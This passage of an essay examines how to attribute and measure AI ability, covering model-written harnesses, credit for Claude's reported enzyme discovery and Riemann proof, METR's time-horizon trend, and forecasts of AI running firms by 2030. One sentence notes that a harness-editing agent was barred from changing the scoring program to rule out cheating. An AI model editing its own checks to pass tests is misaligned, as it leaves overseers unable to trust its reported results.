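Cost matters because a search with almost no skill can succeed if it runs for long enough. One commenter suggested limiting an AI's computing costs to between 10 and 100 times what a person would cost. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, which comes to 25 cents at $30 an hour, so the upper limit would be $25. The smaller o3 run cost $26 per puzzle, just over the limit, and the larger one cost $4,560. GPT-6 Astra cost $340 per game, about 19 to 26 times what ARC Prize paid a tester. But prices fall quickly, and a lower price does not change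 what a system can do. A high price is a reason to report the cost alongside the score, but it counts against the ability itself only when the money paid for blind search.

Finally, a comparison between AI and people should take into account the tools people use. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition between models were due to illegal moves. A harness can reject illegal moves for a model, as chess websites do for human players. If the question is who plays better, the comparison is fairer with the harness, because without it the test also measures whether the model can keep track of the rules and the board.

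Only the first criterion determines whose ability a score reflects, and success on new tasks is evidence about whether it is met. Cost and human tools mainly affect whether a comparison is fair.

### From prompting to training

What counts as the system's own ability also changes as models change. In 2022, step-by-step reasoning depended on examples in the prompt, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, so a sceptic could say that people had supplied the approach. Companies now train models to reason this way, so the same written steps count as the model's own work.

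People get credit for skills their teachers taught them. Greenblatt similarly pointed out that a child left alone in the woods would never learn to program. A skill belongs to someone who can use it without further help, however they acquired it. By that standard, step-by-step reasoning was only partly the model's own in 2022 and is fully its own now.

### Harnesses that models write

A model can also write the harness. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write one for each of 145 text games, including chess and Othello. For each game, the model wrote one function to propose moves and another to check whether a move was legal. The software tried the functions in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, collected up to five failures and passed them back to the model, which revised the code. The software kept many versions of the code and chose which to revise next by balancing promising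 versions against ones it had hardly tried. The process took 14.5 rounds on average and 64 for chess. In new test games, the finished code allowed no illegal moves.

During play, the model chose each move and the code rejected illegal ones. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with its harness won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

Lou and colleagues then had Flash write code that chose the moves, with no model involved during play. On 16 one-player games, this code earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. It did better than GPT-5.2 on three games and worse on five, so the two were about equal. Running the code cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. Greenblatt's removal test gives an odd result here, because the code works without Flash. Flash's contribution was to write the code, which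 is evidence that it can write such code.

Two other methods have an agent study a harness's past failures and rewrite it. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a folder with the code, scores and full run records of every harness it had tried. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files before each new proposal. A typical search tested about 60 harnesses. In a text-classification test, the best harness reached 56.7% when the agent had the full records, 41.3% when it had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it had code, scores and summaries.

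In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a harness whose only tool ran shell commands. One agent diagnosed failures and another edited the harness, predicting which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. The next round of tests checked the predictions, and the software reversed edits that had not worked. The editing agent could not change the model's settings or the program that scored the tasks, which ruled out the easiest ways to cheat. About 34% of the tasks the agent expected to fix did improve, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting harm, and only 12% of its warnings were correct.

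This table compares each finished harness with the best one the search started from:

| Study and test | Start | Finish | Were the test tasks new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, three classification datasets | 40.9% | 48.6% | New examples, same datasets |
| Lee and colleagues, nine other classification datasets | 70.2% | 73.1% | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% | No |
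| Lin and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2 with GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 77.0% | No |
| Lin and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 75.6% | Yes |

The gains on new tasks are smaller than the headline results. Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, so Lee and colleagues' improvement amounts to one or two tasks, and the same 89 tasks guided the search. On SWE-bench Verified, Lin and colleagues' harness used 12% fewer tokens but solved only two more tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance.

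Lin and colleagues also tried their harness with three models from other companies, whose scores rose by 5.1 to 10.1 points. They take this as a sign that the harness contains general engineering experience. But these models attempted the same 89 tasks, so advice specific to those tasks would also have raised their scores. Better evidence comes from *Self-Harness* (2026), in which three models each revised their own harness for three benchmarks. All nine harnesses improved results on tasks not used in the revisions.

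The models wrote these harnesses, but people chose the benchmarks, wrote the scoring programs and designed the search. The models also practised a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action a player takes while learning a game, whereas Lou and colleagues let Flash play thousands of moves before the test began. Their result shows that Flash can write a good harness after long practice, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a game it had never played.

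### Do models absorb their harnesses?

Other parts of the harness may move into the model, as step-by-step reasoning did. Lou and colleagues hope to train the skills in their game-specific harnesses back into the base model. NVIDIA's ARC harness also shrank from six agents to one as models improved.

If models take over the work of harnesses, stronger models should gain less from them. Lin and colleagues see signs of this, since GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points at two reasoning settings other than the one they had optimized for. But the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained 5.1 points, less than two stronger models, which gained 6.3 and 10.1. Time limits also affected the scores. Claude Opus 4.7's large gap between harnesses on the harder GAIA questions is further evidence against a simple trend.

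People are putting more work into harnesses. Buntz (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, no longer writes prompts for Claude and describes his job as "to write loops", which keep an agent working until it meets a set condition. Better models also make harnesses easier to produce. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough to run the search.

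Both trends can continue, because they affect different parts of the harness. Training can teach a model when to plan, retry or check its work, so it no longer needs instructions for these. But training cannot give the model the contents of a file that someone changed this morning, or let it run code by itself. Lin and colleagues' results weakly support this division. Adding only the new memory, tools or control software to the original harness raised its score by 2.2 to 5.6 points, while adding only the new instructions lowered it by 2.3. Differences of two or three points represent only two or three tasks.

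Training may also make a model harder to separate from its harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model to edit its harness and solve tasks in one process. Testing such a model with an unfamiliar harness would probably understate what it can do.

### People inside the system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Their genes are next to a series of repeated DNA sequences, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

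The technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how the researchers chose reverse transcriptases as a test case and had copies of Claude Code search 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The session records show that Claude noticed the unusual repeats by reading the DNA directly.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), an unsigned blog post that compares the company's documents, quotes Anthropic's technical report as describing two phases. In the first, the search ran for 21.5 hours "without human intervention" and produced written reports for human reviewers. In the second, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's announcement, however, described the scientists' part as only the first prompt and the laboratory work.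 The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to the technical report when he credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the same enzymes with colleagues for four years without publishing the results. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared its research with Claude. Bot Mutiny quotes Mestre's concern that the information "was used to train future versions of the models". Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

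If the session records are accurate, Claude deserves credit for spotting the repeats. People deserve credit for choosing an enzyme family where a search was likely to find something, and for directing the later analysis. The reviewers' contribution depends on how many other reports they read and rejected, since picking the one promising lead from many takes expertise. Mestre's unpublished work suggests that the system was new only to the literature, not to science. The enzymes' function is still unknown.

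Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, described guiding the approach to the Riemann proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge's involvement raises fewer doubts about the result, because Lean's checkers accept or reject a proof regardless of who wrote it.

An exact checker also lets us roughly estimate how much computation such guidance saves. Suppose an expert narrows 1,000 plausible approaches to the one that works. Without the expert, the same model could try them in random order and check each attempt with Lean, which would take about 500 attempts on average. The expert's advice would then reduce the computation about 500-fold. If the model would never have generated the right approach, no amount of computation could replace the advice. The proof shows what Claude can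 do with a mathematician who can tell a promising approach from a hopeless one. Finding out which kind of help Alpöge gave would require a run without such a person.

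## Forecasting where such systems stop

An expert, or sometimes a harness, can get a model past a point where it would otherwise fail. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), a forum essay on forecasting AI, concerns whether such help can make up for a basic weakness in the model.

### If the model has a limit, can tools get round it?

The essay defines general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in unfamiliar situations. In June 2024, there were signs that models could not reason this way. They did poorly on puzzles about rearranging blocks, and when researchers disguised the puzzles with meaningless words, even the largest models nearly always failed. They also did poorly on ARC puzzles and at planning trips and meetings.

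The author asked whether this limit was real, whether larger models would overcome it and, if not, whether tools and harnesses could get round it. If nothing could, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was at least one major breakthrough away, and forecasters could not predict its date by extending existing trends. The evidence on harnesses was mixed. Greenblatt's ARC solver had done well, but AutoGPT, a popular 2023 program in which GPT-4 set itself tasks and carried them out, had disappointed people who hoped for useful agents.

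The author gave probabilities and revised them five months later in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*:

| Prediction | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A model alone solves 85% of ARC puzzles before a model with a harness does | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation, with Python and a simple loop, solves 85% | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that does so in the same way | 75% | 90% |
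| Models with tools do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

The main reason for the update was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which solved 52.8% of the disguised block puzzles, compared with 4.3% for the best earlier model. A reader had already discredited the evidence from trip planning by finding many errors in the test.

A month after the update, o3 passed the 85% mark on ARC-AGI-1 with no interpreter, though it had trained on ARC puzzles. The author had given this route only a 20% chance, expecting a harness to supply what training did. *General Reasoning in LLMs* describes the question as "answered to my satisfaction" and finds no basic limit in the design of language models. If progress continues as expected, the author is 85% confident that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research and 80% confident that they will reach AGI. These estimates assume no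 shortage of data or computing power, so the overall probabilities must be somewhat lower.

### Measuring a harness in training compute

Forecasters who extend trends in model training also have to account for improvements outside the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for these improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ reaches a certain score with an enhancement such as a calculator, and a model without the enhancement is estimated to need training computation $C'$ to reach the same score. The gain is then $C'/C$.

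Their example is Toolformer, a small model whose developers trained it to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and GPT-3's took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so

$$\frac{C'}{C} > \frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{1.5\times10^{22}} \approx 20.7$$

Learning to use the tools added only about 0.1% to the cost of training.

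This lower bound assumes that GPT-3's training was as efficient as possible. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), estimates that a later method made training at least three times as efficient. If GPT-3's training could have improved that much, the bound falls to about seven. The gain also depends on the task. Toolformer had access to a translation system but was no better at translation.

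The measure works badly for the systems that matter most today. No amount of extra training would let a bare model identify which of the wholesaler's orders arrived this morning, so $C'$ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give no figure for many agent harnesses. They also do not establish how gains combine, so a forecaster cannot assume that a gain of 20 from tools and a gain of 9 from step-by-step reasoning multiply to 180.

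### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner called such improvements "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His examples included step-by-step reasoning, tools, longer context windows and harnesses. GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-bench tasks, but 14–23% with the harness of the coding agent Devin.

Aschenbrenner expected the effective computation behind the best models to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027. He expected further gains from unhobbling, which the essay's main graph did not include. He predicted that unhobbling would turn chatbots into "drop-in remote workers" that could join a company, learn how it operated and work alone for weeks. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" but gave wide error bars, and said unhobbling might produce only expert chatbots.

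Three changes were expected to extend what these systems can do: longer reasoning, the ability to use an ordinary computer, and a way to give the model the background a new employee picks up in the first month. AI companies have largely delivered the first two. The third is well behind. On *Continual Learning Bench*, the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement from experience.

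The word "unhobbling" also implies that the ability is already in the model. If an agent fails, someone who accepts this can always blame an obstacle that nobody has removed yet. The compute-equivalent gain is a narrower concept, but a measurement can show that it is small.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, measures whole systems by the length, in human working time, of the tasks they complete half the time. METR pays experts to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

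$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. With $\beta = 1$, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 40-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 40 hours. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third and always failed on another third, so retrying could help only with the rest.

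METR tests harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and its own ReAct and Triframe, on a small separate set of tasks to choose one for each model. METR also fixes failures unrelated to ability and limits the number of tokens. Each published horizon therefore measures a model together with a suitable general-purpose harness, and the trend includes progress in harnesses. This makes the trend suitable for forecasting what people will be able to do with AI. Better models probably account for most of the growth, since METR found no significant difference between commercial harnesses and its own.

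*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

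The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or about threefold growth a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

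In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times, such as ignoring people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the present pace, an error of that size moves a forecast by only about four months. It would be a more serious problem if METR had hired better people for its harder tasks, because that could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

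Equal multiples of task time also do not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement. If so, statements such as "progress has doubled" mean little. A forecast about one well-defined task avoids this problem because it only has to predict when a system will first succeed.

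### Work without an exact checker

*ARC-AGI-3* proposes that reasoning models can automate any "verifiable domain", meaning a field where they have enough background knowledge and get exact feedback on their answers. This leaves open whether automation fails in other fields. But the paper also expects automation to spread mainly where companies find it worth paying for data and checkers, which implies that work without them will be hard to automate.

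METR's November update supports this view. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier work, METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when software applied a fixed test.

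However, companies have already trained models without an exact checker. No program can decide whether a reply is helpful, so OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a second model that predicted people's preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved the model's ability to follow instructions more than a 3,900-fold increase in training computation would have. The method works when people can recognize good work quickly. METR's staff may need weeks to find out whether a new test is useful, and the wholesaler may need a year to learn whether a new supplier was a good choice. Progress on such work will probably be slower, but this evidence doesn't show that it will stop.

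### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Patel and Yang argue that employees are valuable largely because of what they learn on the job. METR's tasks leave this out, since they come with full instructions and the people timed for the human baseline are new to the project. METR therefore compares an agent with a new hire or freelancer and warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

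Tests on real work fit this warning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six, including the two that led its index of AI ability, met its standard for an employee. One plausible reason is that the models lacked background, though they may also have been worse at the work itself.

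Driving is the best counterexample. Nobody has written down exactly how a good driver can tell that a cyclist is about to swerve, but neural networks can learn much of this from recorded journeys. So a machine can learn a skill that nobody has put into words, if it has enough examples. But the clerk's sense of which courier's excuses to believe may rest on a few dozen phone calls that nobody recorded. Such knowledge is a serious obstacle for current systems, and recording more of a firm's work would remove only part of that obstacle.

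### Truly new ideas

According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, François Chollet has held that language models mostly match new problems to ones in their training data, and so could never do the work of AI researchers. *ARC-AGI-3*, which he co-wrote, makes a weaker claim. It acknowledges that AI can produce new scientific results, citing one in quantum physics, but says "paradigm-shifting innovation" is well out of reach.

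The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against the older claim, because there was no existing proof to copy. It is weaker evidence against the newer one, because Riemann had posed the problem in 1859, Alpöge guided the approach and Lean could check the result. The models failed at METR's test-design task, which has none of these advantages, so choosing a good question may be harder for them than answering one.

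"Truly new" is also a poor basis for a forecast unless someone defines it in advance. Most scientists never start a new paradigm, and a wholesaler can do well for decades without an original idea. Even if AI systems can't produce anything truly new, most paid work would still be open to automation.

### The physical world

Aschenbrenner expected AI to take over remote work first and allowed that robotics might take longer. The slow arrival of self-driving cars supports this, though part of the delay came from having to prove safety over millions of miles, which a better model would not speed up much.

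A system can avoid part of the problem by giving physical work to other machines or to people. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system in which GPT-4 planned chemical experiments, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and gave instructions to human helpers. Andon Labs' shops also rely on staff for physical work. Whether physical work limits such a system therefore depends on whether its human helpers count as part of the system.

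### The forecasts so far

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) has the most detailed figures on which research tasks agents can finish alone. By its estimate, OpenAI's agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. This doesn't fit well with a simple theory that agents do best where their work can be checked automatically, because software tests can check much of the code, while watching a training run involves some judgement.

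Agents now complete about half of METR's tasks that take humans around 40 hours, but only about half of OpenAI's tasks that take around three. This 13-fold difference equals just over a year of progress at the current rate. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over and the two organizations define success differently. But the growth rates are similar. With $\beta = 1$, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled about every 4.6 months.

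Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives the example of MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When the test came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. That August, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022. The actual score, about 50%, was far above the top of their range, and the median machine-learning researcher had expected even less. Aschenbrenner picked this case to argue for fast progress, so it may not be typical.

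Cotra, who works at METR, also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Models had reached about 40 hours by the autumn. These records are a good reason to raise cautious forecasts about tests with clear scores. They are weaker evidence about shops and taxis, where early enthusiasts were often wrong.

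Many of the fastest forecasts assume that AI will speed up AI research. *General Reasoning in LLMs* lists this speedup as a key feature of both Aschenbrenner's essay and "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and says it depends largely on whether models can reason in unfamiliar fields. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But METR's trend comes mainly from software tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence about how well AI will choose research questions.

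Faster research is also weaker evidence than it may seem for AI's ability to replace researchers. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, research would go twice as fast if AI did half the work almost instantly and people did the other half as slowly as before. If that remaining half is choosing questions and judging results, the doubling isn't evidence about whether AI can do it.

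### Will AI run a company by 2030?

The claim "AI will run a company by 2030" is too vague to be right or wrong. A usable version fixes the system boundary, the human help, the cost, the reliability and the duration. For example:

*By the end of 2030, will commercially available models in a general-purpose harness have run ten small wholesale firms for a year, with at least eight making a profit after paying for the AI, and with people spending no more than five hours a week per firm on management?*

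This version lets warehouse workers move the boxes, which avoids most of the physical problem. If the system also includes the founder, the answer is already yes, since founders ran businesses with agents in 2026. If no person may take part, the answer is probably no, however good the models become, because someone still has to sign the lease unless the law changes.

Forecasters need a record of the hours people spend helping the system. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how to keep one. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The forecasting question should also list the decisions people may make, because five hours a week spent choosing products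 could account for most of the firm's success, while five hours spent signing forms would help little.

The cost limit could change the forecast by years. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which few small wholesalers could pay. The same firms might count as a success only without the limit, although it would matter less as prices fell.

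The success rate a forecast requires matters even more. Suppose each AI-run firm has an independent 10% chance of making a profit. If people start 50 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%, so a forecast that needs only one success is almost certain to come true. A forecast that eight out of ten firms will make a profit is extremely unlikely to. The chance of success also falls the longer a system has to run. A system with a 5% chance of a ruinous mistake each month has a 54% chance of avoiding one for a year and only a 16% chance of avoiding one for three years.

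METR's trend gives rough dates for when a system could handle a task that takes a person a year, or 2,000 hours. The table starts from September 2026, with a horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks and three hours on work like OpenAI's. The last row assumes $\beta = 1$.

| Requirement | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's kind of task, half succeed | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
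| Work like OpenAI's, half succeed | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| Work like OpenAI's, four in five succeed | Early 2030 | Spring 2033 |

The dates come from extending a trend years beyond the data. The table also treats a company's year as a single 2,000-hour task, which makes it too pessimistic, because much of the wholesaler's year consists of short jobs that barely depend on each other. It may be too optimistic about finding customers, since all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' latest test lost money. For the version with ten firms, some dates fall before 2030 and others after, so the trend doesn't justify a confident answer either way.
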